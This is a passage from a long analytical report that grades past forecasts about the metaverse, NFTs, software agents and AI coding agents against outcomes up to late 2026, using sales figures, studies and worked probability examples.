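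The losses alone do not prove that the plan failed. Zuckerberg wrote in his 2021 letter that Meta would sell its devices at cost or at a loss to reach more people, although he added that it should "make sure we don't lose too much money along the way". Some of the spending went on glasses and research that may pay off later. Revenue is a better guide to demand, and it was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2021.

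Headset sales were weaker than the totals suggest, because the totals include glasses, whose sales were growing. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, expected weak Quest headset sales to "more than offset" that growth at the end of 2025 (UploadVR, 2025). *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (Output Lag, 2026) reports that the same thing happened in the third quarter of 2026, when Reality Labs' revenue fell 6% from a year earlier to $443 million as Quest sales dropped, and the division lost $4.13 billion. Meta expects Reality Labs to lose $18–19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. Zuckerberg told investors that, to put AI first, Meta would release new virtual-reality devices only when it had "major breakthroughs".

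Horizon Worlds, Meta's social virtual world, was supposed to bring people to its headsets. *Meta Reverses Horizon Worlds VR Shutdown Days After Announcing It* (Cripps) reports that it never had more than a few hundred thousand monthly users. On 17 March 2026, Meta told users that Quest headsets would lose access on 15 June and that Horizon Worlds would continue on phones (Ahmad, 2026, *Meta U-turns on Horizon Worlds VR shutdown after user backlash*). Meta's notice added that nobody could build, publish or update virtual-reality worlds after that date. Meta reversed the VR shutdown days after announcing it, following a backlash from users.

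Users complained, and Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, reversed the decision within days. Carey (2026), in *Meta Backtracks on Horizon Worlds VR Shutdown as Strategy Shifts to Mobile*, quotes him promising access in virtual reality "for the foreseeable future". The reversal was only partial. Road to VR's *Meta to Keep Existing ‘Horizon Worlds’ VR Experiences on Life Support* explains that some existing worlds would stay open, and by July TechSpot described the app as in maintenance mode.

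The phone version has done better. Parameter (2026) reports 45 million total downloads, including 1.5 million in the first weeks of 2026, up 53% on the same period a year earlier. Downloads overstate use, as Second Life's 12 million accounts did. Still, more people seem willing to try a virtual world on a device they already own than to buy a headset for it.

### Headsets and crowds

According to eMarketer, Zuckerberg admitted in 2021 that virtual and augmented reality could not yet create truly convincing experiences, but he expected better designs and sharper displays, probably within a decade.

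Making a headset both convincing and comfortable is hard because each improvement tends to add weight or heat. A person with good eyesight can distinguish about 60 pixels per degree of vision. At that sharpness, a display covering 100 degrees horizontally and vertically would need 6,000 × 6,000 pixels for each eye, or 72 million in total. The Quest 3, which Meta released in 2023, has about 9 million. The headset must also redraw the scene at least 70 times a second and respond to a turn of the head within about 20 milliseconds, or many people feel sick. More pixels require a faster chip, which requires a bigger battery and more cooling, all worn on the head.

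When people look at something close in the real world, their eyes turn inwards and refocus together. In most headsets, their eyes turn towards an object that appears near but have to keep focusing at a fixed distance. This mismatch can cause eye strain and headaches, and correcting it takes different optics, not just better chips.

Meta's next device, the Meta VR Glasses, weighs about 100 grams, compared with about 500 for a Quest 3, because a separate box connected by a cable does the computing. Output Lag says the glasses will go on sale in spring 2027. They will cost $1,299.99, whereas Zuckerberg's letter described cheap, subsidised devices. His claim about hardware may therefore come true by 2031 without making his claim about a billion people much more likely to come true.

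Large crowds are difficult to support in a virtual space because the number of data streams grows roughly with the square of the number of people. If everyone can see everyone else, each person's device must receive the movements of all the others, so *n* people require *n*(*n* − 1) streams. For 100 people that is 9,900 streams, and for 10,000 it is almost 100 million.

Game companies have several ways around this, but each gives up part of what Ball described. They can split a crowd into many copies of the same place, as Epic Games did for the *Fortnite* concert. They can send full detail only for the nearest people, which is fine for a stadium but bad for meeting someone across a square. They can also slow time, as the space game *EVE Online* does when thousands of players fight in one place. Time there slows to as little as a tenth of normal speed so that the servers can keep up, which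 people will accept in a space battle but not in a conversation.

### Goods that move between games

Metaverse and NFT promoters both promised that people would be able to buy an item once and use it anywhere. This is technically difficult because an item in a game is mostly a set of instructions for that game. A gun in *Counter-Strike* has a shape, which a standard file can carry fairly easily. It also has a rate of fire, a recoil and a sound, and characters need animations to hold it. Another game's designers have to rebuild the rest in their own software and then make sure the gun is not unfairly powerful.

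An NFT doesn't help with any of that work. It can prove to any game that a player holds a particular token, but the studio still decides what, if anything, appears on the screen.

The commercial difficulty is worse. Suppose a player pays a studio $20 for a costume, and a rival studio spends a few thousand dollars making that costume work in its own game. The rival gets none of the $20 and may lose a costume sale. It would do the work only if the feature attracted enough new players to cover the expense and any lost sales. A small studio looking for an audience might agree, but the owners of popular games, where players would most want to use their items, have the least to gain.

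The French publisher Ubisoft began issuing NFT equipment for *Ghost Recon Breakpoint* in December 2021. Four months later, it announced that it would release no new items for the game. The items had never worked in any other game. In October 2021, Valve, which owns the largest PC game store, banned games that issue or exchange NFTs. Mojang, the maker of *Minecraft*, ruled out NFTs in July 2022, partly because scarce items would exclude some players.

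Meta's fees gave it little reason to welcome goods from other companies' shops. Zuckerberg's letter had promised interoperable goods and low fees for creators "in as many cases as possible". In April 2022 Meta announced that it would take up to 47.5% of the price of goods that people sold in Horizon Worlds, with 30% going to the headset's shop and 17.5% to Horizon itself.

Portable goods do work where one company controls all the places they are used. A Roblox player keeps the same avatar and clothes across millions of games, because Roblox wrote the rules for all of them and takes a share of every sale. The demand for portable goods was therefore probably real, but the forecasts wrongly assumed that competitors would cooperate to meet it.

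In January 2022, Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian predicted that within five years 90% of people would refuse to play a game that did not properly value their time, and that blockchain games would be the norm. The five years end next month. *Axie Infinity*, the leading blockchain game when he made the prediction, had about 2.7 million daily players at its peak in late 2021. Players earned tokens that held their value only while new players kept buying them, and most players left when the price fell.

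### Lasting ownership and automatic royalties

NFT sellers promised permanent ownership, but Wang, Gao and Wei found that the items behind a quarter of the contracts they checked were already inaccessible by 2022. The main reason is the price of storage on Ethereum, which charged about 20,000 units of "gas", its measure of computing work, to store 32 bytes. A one-megabyte picture fills 32,768 such slots, so storing it would have taken about 655 million units. At 50 billionths of an ether per unit and $3,000 per ether, both ordinary prices for 2021, that would have cost about $98,000. Cheaper methods existed, but they still cost tens of thousands of dollars.

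Very small pictures can go on the blockchain. The makers of CryptoPunks, a collection of 10,000 portraits 24 pixels wide, put them all there in August 2021. Many other projects use IPFS, a file-sharing network in which a file's address is computed from its contents. Nobody can secretly swap the picture, since a different file would have a different address, but the picture disappears if everyone stops keeping a copy. Someone has to keep paying for storage, and a project whose tokens have lost their value has little money or reason to do so.

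Artists had more to lose from the second promise, that they would automatically receive a share of every resale. The token itself usually could not enforce this, though many people believed it did. The basic ERC-721 contract records that a token has moved from one address to another, but not whether the owner sold it, gave it away or moved it between her own accounts. It also has no price from which to calculate a percentage. A later standard, ERC-2981, lets a marketplace look up in a contract how much royalty is due on a given price and to whom, but explicitly leaves payment voluntary.

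Creators received NFT royalties only as long as marketplaces chose to pay them. The investment firm Galaxy Digital calculated in October 2022 that creators on Ethereum had received $1.8 billion in royalties. But a 7.5% royalty on a $10,000 sale is $750, and a marketplace that skipped it could offer traders a better deal. Several marketplaces began doing so in 2022.

OpenSea, then the largest marketplace, tried to stop this in November 2022 with a tool that let new collections block rival marketplaces that didn't pay royalties. The rivals found ways around it and kept taking OpenSea's customers. OpenSea dropped the tool in August 2023 and made royalties optional, immediately for new collections and from the following spring for older ones. Some newer tokens enforce royalties by allowing only approved programs to move them, but their owners can't trade them anywhere they like, which NFTs were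 also supposed to allow.

Royalties complicate the rule that capability claims are safer than adoption claims. The software worked as specified, and a demonstration in 2021 would have shown royalties being paid. The promise still failed because it depended on competing marketplaces continuing to collect royalties even though doing so lost them business.

### Trading and wash trading

NFT trading rose from less than $100 million in 2020 to about $25 billion in 2021, according to the data company DappRadar. DappRadar's total for 2022 was almost the same, but most of that trading took place in the first few months. OpenSea alone handled about $5 billion in January 2022. CryptoSlam, another data company, counted about $8.9 billion across the whole market in 2024 and $5.6 billion in 2025. By November 2025, monthly sales had fallen to about $320 million, roughly 6% of what OpenSea alone had handled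 at the peak in January 2022.

The long-range NFT forecasts have not yet reached their target dates, but the market would now need an extraordinary recovery to meet them. Starting from CryptoSlam's figure for 2025, it would have to double every year to reach Grand View Research's $211.72 billion in 2030, and grow by almost 90% a year to reach the $130 billion in the GAO's forecast. Barbour's forecast for game publishers, $15.46 billion in 2027, is nearly three times the value of all NFT sales in 2025.

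Some of the NFT trading at the peak was fake. In wash trading, someone sells an NFT to another account they control, to make it look popular or raise its apparent price. This is easy on a blockchain, where one person can open any number of accounts without giving a name. But the transactions are publicly recorded, so researchers can look for tokens that return to an earlier owner, or for buyers and sellers whose money came from the same account.

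Estimates of NFT wash trading vary widely. In *NFT Wash Trading*, von Wachter, Jensen and colleagues (2022) examined the 52 largest collections from January 2018 to mid-November 2021. They found suspicious patterns in only 2% of sales, which may have inflated trading volume by as much as $149.5 million. They called this a lower bound but thought wash trading was less common than many people believed. In December 2022, an analyst known as hildobby on the data site Dune estimated that wash trades made up 58% of that year's NFT trading volume on Ethereum.

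The two estimates differ partly because one is a share of the number of sales and the other a share of their value, and a few wash trades can be very large. More importantly, the incentives changed in January 2022, when a marketplace called LooksRare opened and began to reward users with tokens in proportion to the value of their trades. A hypothetical trader who sold an NFT to herself for $1 million, paid the 2% fee of $20,000, and received tokens worth $50,000 would make $30,000 without needing a customer. Wash traders favoured collections with no royalty, because a royalty would have added to the cost.

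*A Game of NFTs* (La Morgia, Mei and colleagues, 2022) compared wash trading to collect marketplace rewards with the older trick of pushing up a token's price and selling it to someone else. It identified $3.4 billion of wash trading in 5.66% of all NFT collections. More than 80% of the attempts to collect rewards made a profit, and the successful ones on LooksRare gained just over $1 million on average. Pushing up the price was riskier because the trader still had to find a real buyer.

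Wash trading harms forecasts as well as buyers, because fake trades in the starting figure inflate the forecast for every later year in proportion. Real demand also fell less than recorded volume, because some of the trades that disappeared were fake.

### What has lasted

Defenders of the metaverse can point out that people do live part of their lives in virtual worlds, and that more do so each year. Roblox had 47 million daily users in the third quarter of 2021, just before Facebook changed its name, and more than three times as many four years later. In 2024 it paid $923 million to the people who made its games, and Epic Games paid $352 million to people who built things in *Fortnite*. Zuckerberg hoped the metaverse would support creators, and these creators are making a living from something that fits much of his description. On this view, the forecasters were right that people would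 socialise and spend money in shared 3D spaces, but wrong about headsets and a single connected network.

Second Life is a similar example on a smaller scale. Linden Lab reported in early 2022 that its users traded goods and services worth about $650 million a year, and that creators had cashed out more than $80 million. It has kept a loyal community for over two decades, although the companies that opened virtual offices there in 2007 left long ago. For users who have disabilities or live far from anyone who shares their interests, it does what the early enthusiasts said it would.

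This is good evidence against the claim that nobody wanted virtual worlds. It supports the forecasts less, because Second Life, Roblox and *Fortnite* were all popular before 2021. Gartner, Gates and McKinsey predicted that virtual worlds would spread from play to work, shopping and education, which has not happened. A forecast that existing games would keep growing on phones and computers would have been right.

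NFTs have also kept some uses, mostly where the token is valuable as a record rather than as a picture. The Ethereum Name Service issues tokens that work as readable names for blockchain accounts. Uniswap, an automated exchange for digital currencies, has used NFTs as receipts for deposits, since each deposit has its own terms. The company Courtyard keeps physical trading cards in a vault and sells tokens that holders can exchange for the cards. In each case the holder relies on one identifiable program or company to honour the token, rather than on the goodwill of strangers.

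Loyalty schemes, which Forrester expected brands to adopt in 2023, have a poorer record. Starbucks tested one that rewarded customers with NFTs and closed it in March 2024. Nike announced later that year that it would wind down RTFKT, the NFT studio it had bought in December 2021. Both companies already had popular products and customers they could reward through an ordinary app, without a blockchain.

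## Promises about AI agents against what happened

In the mid-1990s, researchers and software companies promised agents that would arrange trips and run errands, but hardly any reached the public. Promises made since 2024 have been more accurate, at least in programming. Coding agents have come close to what their promoters predicted, though usually late. Agents for shopping, travel and office work were still clumsy at the end of 2025.

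### The software agents of the 1990s

In 1995 BusinessWeek described Telescript, a programming language for agents that could act by themselves across a network. The magazine's example, quoted in Elon University's archive of old predictions, was an agent that searches for the best 30-year mortgage and orders the application form.

In their 1999 reappraisal of the field, *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, Nwana and Ndumu described what an agent would need to plan a trip from a town near London to the East Coast of the United States. The agent would negotiate with other agents acting for airlines, hotels, railways and car-hire firms. It would have to find them first, and people still compiled directories of agents by hand. It would also need a common language for its requests. Internet protocols could carry a message between two computers, but the languages researchers had proposed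 for the contents were ambiguous.

Both sides would also have to define their terms the same way. "First leg" is clear in a travel booking but may mean something else in another program. Airlines kept flight data in old databases, each of which needed its own translation software. News of a strike or a storm came in ordinary English, which the agents could not interpret.

Researchers handled planning well and could write programs that booked the flight before the taxi. Nwana and Ndumu complained that their colleagues kept publishing on planning and logic while avoiding the duller problems that stopped anyone from deploying an agent. One air-traffic control system reached field tests at Sydney airport before its backers dropped it, partly because of old software and politics. Pattie Maes of MIT had proposed assistants that would learn by watching people work, but researchers settled for programs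 that recommended films and CDs from a user's profile.

Nwana and Ndumu's example of a really useful request was a report on six competitors' latest financial results, compiled from the internet for no more than £400 in access fees. Virtually no system could do that in 1999. Research tools built on language models began to produce such reports around the start of 2025. Someone who predicted in 1995 that they would arrive by 2000 would have expected a five-year wait, but the actual wait was about 30 years, a delay factor of about six.

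### The Semantic Web

*The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001) proposed to get around the language problem by adding machine-readable information to ordinary web pages. In its opening story, Lucy asks her agent to book physiotherapy for her mother. The agent gets the prescription from the doctor's agent and looks for well-rated clinics within 20 miles that her mother's insurance covers. It then compares their free appointments with Lucy's diary and her brother Pete's. Pete dislikes the first plan because the hospital is across town, so he has his agent repeat the search with stricter preferences.

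Each fact on a page would become a "triple" with a subject, a verb and an object, such as "Dr Hartman / works at / this clinic". Each term would have its own web identifier, so no program could confuse a postal address with an address to a crowd. Files called ontologies would define how the terms relate and supply rules for drawing conclusions. For example, a program could conclude that an address is in New York State if its city code belongs to a city there. To decide whether to trust an answer, an agent could request the reasoning behind it and check each step. Digital signatures would show who had supplied the facts.

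Berners-Lee and colleagues wrote that machines would comprehend "semantic documents and data, not human speech and writings". People therefore had to label the pages, and in the story the clinic's office manager does this with off-the-shelf software.

A real office manager would have had little reason to label the clinic's pages until many patients used agents, and patients had little reason to use agents until many clinics had done so. Suppose Lucy's request needs five organisations to have labelled their pages, and one in five organisations overall has. If their decisions are independent, all five will have done so for about one request in 3,000.

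Five years later, in *The Semantic Web Revisited*, Shadbolt, Berners-Lee and Hall (2006) acknowledged that the idea "remains largely unrealized". Many shopping bots existed, but programmers had built each one by hand for a particular task. Shadbolt et al. argued that agents could flourish only once standards were well established, and that the standards were making steady progress. In *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?*, Hendler (2007) found few real-world examples. In *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!*, McBurney and Luck (2007) replied that agent technologies were everywhere. Both could be right if techniques from agent research had spread into ordinary software while nobody had an agent like Lucy's.

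Parts of the Semantic Web did last. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen point to schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling web pages, and to the databases of linked facts behind Google's information panels. The more ambitious logical layers found few users, partly because they were complicated and clashed with how companies' databases work. For example, if a timetable lists no flight on Tuesday, an ordinary database treats that as meaning there is no flight, while the Semantic Web's logic treats it as unknown whether there is one.

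Language models removed much of the need for labels but have done less to solve the problem of trust. Lucy's agent would have given her a chain of reasoning she could check, but a language model can produce a false statement that looks just like a true one.

### Recent promises and their grades

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Reflections* (2025) that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He expected AI to be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and said that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code".

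Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, set a target in September 2024 of a billion agents on its Agentforce product by the end of 2025. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that Meta would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. That spring he made a narrower claim, recorded in Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's work on coding agents.

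Gartner predicted in June 2025 that organisations would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. One of its analysts repeated the forecast in August 2026, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026).

| Claim | Made | Due | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benioff: a billion agents on Agentforce | September 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
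| Altman: agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Too vague |
| Zuckerberg: an AI mid-level engineer | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Too vague |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of the code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed across the industry; met late at Anthropic |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all of the code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Missed across the industry; arguable at Anthropic |
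| Zuckerberg: AI writes most code for Meta's coding agents | Spring 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Probably met on time |
| Gartner: organisations cancel over 40% of agent projects | June 2025 | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

Benioff's prediction is the clearest miss. Salesforce reported about 18,500 Agentforce deals by early December 2025, so each deal would have had to produce about 54,000 agents for his prediction to come true. He could have come closer only by counting something very small, such as a single customer conversation, as an agent.

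Altman's sentence can hardly be wrong, because "may see" allows either outcome and he did not say how large a material change would be. Programmers were already giving whole tasks to agents in 2025, so the first half was true in at least one occupation. The second half is less certain. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over into finished software. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

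The time needed for review limits the gain. Suppose a change takes six hours to write and four to review. An agent that cuts the writing to half an hour reduces the total from ten hours to four and a half, so the work is more than twice as fast. If the agent's code takes six hours to review instead of four, the total is six and a half hours and the work is only about 1.5 times as fast.

Zuckerberg's second claim is easier to check than his first because its wording is more precise. There is no agreed test for a mid-level engineer, and an AI can write code as well as one while being much worse at deciding what to build. The second claim has a threshold of one half and a deadline, and he explicitly excluded autocomplete. Settling it would still require Meta's own count for those projects. "Probably met" is an inference from Google and Anthropic, which both passed one half across their much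 larger bodies of code before his deadline.

### How much of the code AI writes

Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to measure it. Taylor marked Amodei's claim false after six months and rejected lines of code as a relevant measure. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interprets the claim more charitably, as about Anthropic alone, and argues that it was still untrue seven months after he made it.

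By January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's filing for its share listing is more reliable, since companies are legally liable for what they tell investors. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), the filing says Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Anthropic therefore probably crossed 90% between 7 and 18 months after Amodei spoke, a delay factor of 1.2 to 3 relative to the six months he allowed.

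Other companies are further behind. The AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 50% in autumn 2025 to 75% in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The same article cites a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports 47% from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Both surveys rely on programmers' own estimates, but the results are so far below 90% that imprecision would not change the industry's grade.

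The share is rising quickly. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, agents started more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). An S-curve through those two points would reach 90% around October 2027. Two points are not much to fit a curve to, and a pull request can be one line or thousands, but this suggests that Amodei's forecast for the industry may eventually come true, after about five times as long as he predicted.

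A 90% share is also weaker evidence about programmers' jobs than it seems. According to Anthropic's filing, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 and still does, while Claude adds 4,400. Claude's share is then about 98%, although the engineer writes as much as before. People at Anthropic do write less, as Cherny's account of his own work shows, but the percentage alone could not establish that.

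Amodei said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. Business Insider's report, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), emphasised that AI "and not software developers" could be writing all the code within a year. *Claim Chowder* describes saving the prediction in the expectation of laughing at it a year later, but concludes that Amodei, though not exactly right, had mostly oversimplified.

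### Gartner's cancellation forecast

Gartner's analyst expected cancellations because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate control of risks. He warned that suppliers were moving from fixed subscriptions to charging by use, which can push a project far over budget. He compared agents to a car whose engine and accelerator had improved faster than its steering and brakes. He advised using agents for expensive, valuable work where the company can tolerate mistakes, and keeping them in an isolated environment with backups.

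The forecast gives a threshold and a date, but whether it proves correct will depend on which projects are counted. Suppose companies start 100 agent projects in 2025, 200 in 2026 and 400 in 2027. By the end of 2027 they have cancelled 60% of the first group, 40% of the second and 10% of the third, whose projects have had little time to fail. That is 180 of 700 projects, or 26%, which is below the forecast's threshold. Counting only the projects from 2025 gives 60%, which is well above it.

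Even if Gartner's prediction of cancelled projects clearly came true, it would be weaker evidence against agents than it sounds. Companies cancel many software projects, and trying several cheap experiments and keeping the best is a reasonable way to learn about a new tool. To show that agents were especially disappointing, Gartner would need the cancellation rate for comparable projects without agents.

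### Newport's case that agents failed in 2025

*Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, by Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, is the best-known argument that the promises failed. Newport starts with Altman's sentence and a related promise by Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, that in 2025 ChatGPT would begin "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Benioff was meanwhile predicting a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

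Newport agrees that coding agents had become impressive, but argues that the industry wrongly assumed the same skill would extend to other work. His main example is ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's product for acting on websites, which spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property site. He concludes that nobody knows how to build the promised digital employees, and hopes people will respond to what AI can do now rather than to predictions.

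He supports this by citing two critics who disagree with each other. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime sceptic, told him that language models would never be able to deliver on the promises. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained of "overpredictions" but expected a "Decade of the Agent". A reader who believes Marcus would consider capable agents extremely unlikely, while one who believes Karpathy would mostly expect them to arrive later.

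Newport's criticism of Weil's promise was right. A product that gets stuck on a menu until a person steps in cannot be trusted to book a hotel, even if it sometimes succeeds. But one failure is only an anecdote, and his wider conclusion is hard to reconcile with the success of coding agents. A company could already give them a task and get back finished work, which is a large part of what it wants from an employee.

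In programming, events in 2026 went against Marcus. Agents built on language models came to write most of the code at Anthropic and Google, and their share of pull requests on GitHub more than doubled in six months. Marcus could fairly reply that people still choose the work and review it. The same growth is a problem for Newport's advice to look only at present capabilities, because a plan based on agents' share of pull requests in March would have been badly out of date by September. Newport's argument remains persuasive outside programming, since rapid progress on code does not show that an agent can handle a property website.

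### Why coding came first

Even in the industry, not everyone expected code to lead. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that the technology had improved about as fast as he expected over the previous three years, but that he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code".

Agents have advanced further in coding partly because a computer can check code. Programmers can write tests that run automatically, and AI companies can use the same kind of test in training, rewarding the model whenever its program passes. A good holiday plan is much harder to reward automatically. In a mid-2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, an AI developer said that this kind of training had produced more progress in maths and code than in subjective tasks. He considered the gap "very much a temporary obstacle".

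Checking also helps while an agent is working. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. It completes the whole task without a mistake only 36% of the time:

0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36

If a test catches every mistake and the agent can try each failed step once more, the chance of getting a step right rises to 99.75% and the chance of completing the task to 95%:

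(1 − 0.05²)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.95

Real tests miss some mistakes, and an agent that misunderstands a step may well misunderstand it again, so the true gain is smaller. But the example shows how a model with the same basic skill can be useful in one job and useless in another.

Coding agents also have tools that suit language models, because they can read files, run commands and receive error messages entirely as text. A web agent often has to interpret a picture of a page, find the right button and work out whether the click did anything, on a site designed for a person with a mouse. Programmers can also undo a coding agent's changes, since they routinely keep earlier versions of their code, while an agent that books the wrong non-refundable flight has already spent the money.

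Shopping and travel agents also have to deal with businesses that have their own interests, a difficulty Nwana and Ndumu recognised in 1999. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon for customers. A shop that makes money by showing people advertisements and recommendations has reason to keep out software that ignores both. Better models won't remove that obstacle, which resembles the one that kept game studios from accepting one another's goods.

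Office tasks vary more in how easily they can be checked. Matching invoices to payments is close to coding, because the totals either agree or they don't. A briefing is mostly text too, but only the manager it is written for can judge whether it covers the right things, and she may not notice an error until after the meeting. If checking is the main constraint, agents should become reliable at accounts and data entry well before they can be trusted with negotiation or strategy. A single forecast for "office agents" therefore combines tasks that agents may master years apart.

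### Agent washing

"Agent washing" means relabelling ordinary software, such as a chatbot or a program that follows fixed rules, as an AI agent. Gartner estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually sold them. The number depends heavily on how Gartner defines an agent, but even if it were several times higher, most of the companies would still not qualify.

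Complaints about relabelling date back at least to the first wave of agents. In 1999, Nwana and Ndumu complained of "too much 're-labelling' of old concepts", and of researchers who used several agents where one ordinary program would have worked better. Elon University's *Hype List*, an undated warning to software companies, says that database companies hurt themselves in the 1980s by advertising "natural-language" interfaces, which led customers to expect too much. It predicts even greater disappointment with "intelligent agents".

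A chatbot relabelled as an agent counts towards a target like Benioff's billion agents, which makes adoption look faster. If the customer then cancels it for failing to do an agent's work, it also counts towards Gartner's 40%, which makes agents look less reliable. Anyone scoring either forecast needs to decide what qualifies as an agent before counting. The tests that Staufer and colleagues used for their index are a reasonable start, since a buyer can watch whether a product chooses its own tools and completes several steps from one instruction.

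A demonstration does not always prove that an AI agent can do a task, because people may be doing it out of sight. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete purchases using AI, with defrauding investors. They alleged that contractors in the Philippines had processed the orders by hand and that the app's automation rate was effectively zero.

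## Controlled tests of virtual-reality work and of AI agents

In a controlled test, researchers choose the task and watch how it gets done, so a company can't pass off hidden human labour as the work of a machine. One such test in 2022 gave an early sign of problems with virtual offices. In tests of AI agents, performance has improved rapidly from a very low starting point, most clearly on tasks that a computer can mark.

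### A full week of office work in virtual reality

In *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week*, Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues (2022) had 16 university staff in Germany, Britain and Slovenia do their normal jobs for five eight-hour days in a virtual-reality headset and for five days at an ordinary desk. Half started with the headset and half with the desk, so that practice would not favour either. The virtual screen matched the real one in size, shape and resolution.

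| Average over the week | Desk | Headset |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, out of 100 | 34.4 | 46.5 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 73.9 | 54.7 |
| Frustration, from 1 to 7 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Simulator sickness score | 9.2 | 34.3 |
| Typing speed, words per minute | 46.9 | 43.1 |
| Length of a break, minutes | 7.4 | 10.3 |

The sickness score with the headset was nearly four times the score at the desk. It falls in the worst category of the usual scale, though that category may be too harsh because the scale is based mostly on military simulators.

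Two more people gave up on their first day in the headset, one with a migraine and the other with nausea and anxiety. The averages exclude them and so understate how badly the headset suited the people who tried it. Of the 16 who finished, only three preferred it. One described "45 minutes of high performance and then 3 hours of headache". Nine liked how it shut out distractions, and all 16 could imagine using a better headset for limited periods.

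Biener and colleagues gave people one small screen and no mouse so that the two settings would match, deliberately choosing not to test the best possible virtual office. This removed one of a headset's main advantages, room for as many screens as someone wants. Eye fatigue fell faster over the week in the headset than at the desk, so some of the discomfort may have come from unfamiliarity.

The study appeared six months after Bill Gates predicted that most virtual meetings would move into 3D. People can tolerate a headset for an hour even if they could not wear it all day, so the study does not directly refute him. It is stronger evidence against virtual offices. If 2 people in 18 cannot work in a headset, a team of ten has about a 69% chance of including at least one such person, and would then need a second way of working together. That figure is imprecise because it is based on only two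 drop-outs. Any employer could have repeated the experiment for the price of a few headsets, and would probably have learned more from it than from surveys of what executives expected.

### Why long tasks are hard for agents

An agent often fails because it has to get many steps right in a row. If each step independently succeeds with probability *p*, the agent completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

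| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

Short demonstrations hide most differences in reliability. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes three steps 97% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable does so 99.7% of the time. An audience could not tell the two apart, yet the second agent can take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. A demonstration can therefore make a weak agent look finished or a large improvement look negligible.

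Steps in real tasks are not independent, partly because an agent can check its work. If an agent gets 5% of steps wrong, checks that fix four-fifths of those errors raise its chance of getting all 20 steps of a task right from 36% to 82%. But an agent can also change a right answer to a wrong one. If the same checks spoil 5% of the steps it had right, 5.75% of steps end up wrong, and its chance of success falls to 31%, which is worse than not checking.

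*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes evidence of that kind of damage. Asking models to reconsider their answers can lead them to change correct answers to wrong ones. In other experiments, early mistakes made later mistakes more likely in models that answered without reasoning first. But Qwen3, a Chinese model, stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn when it reasoned first. Coding agents can avoid some of this damage by relying on software tests instead of reconsidering their work unaided.

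Agents are also much more reliable on some tasks than on others. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half its tasks and 90.1% on the other half. Its average is still 95%, but it completes 55% of 20-step tasks instead of the 36% it would complete if it got 95% of steps right on every task. Average reliability per step is therefore a poor guide to how many tasks an agent will finish, so researchers need to test whole tasks.

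### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task rather than the agent's working time, since agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people.

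METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled programmers and security specialists to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

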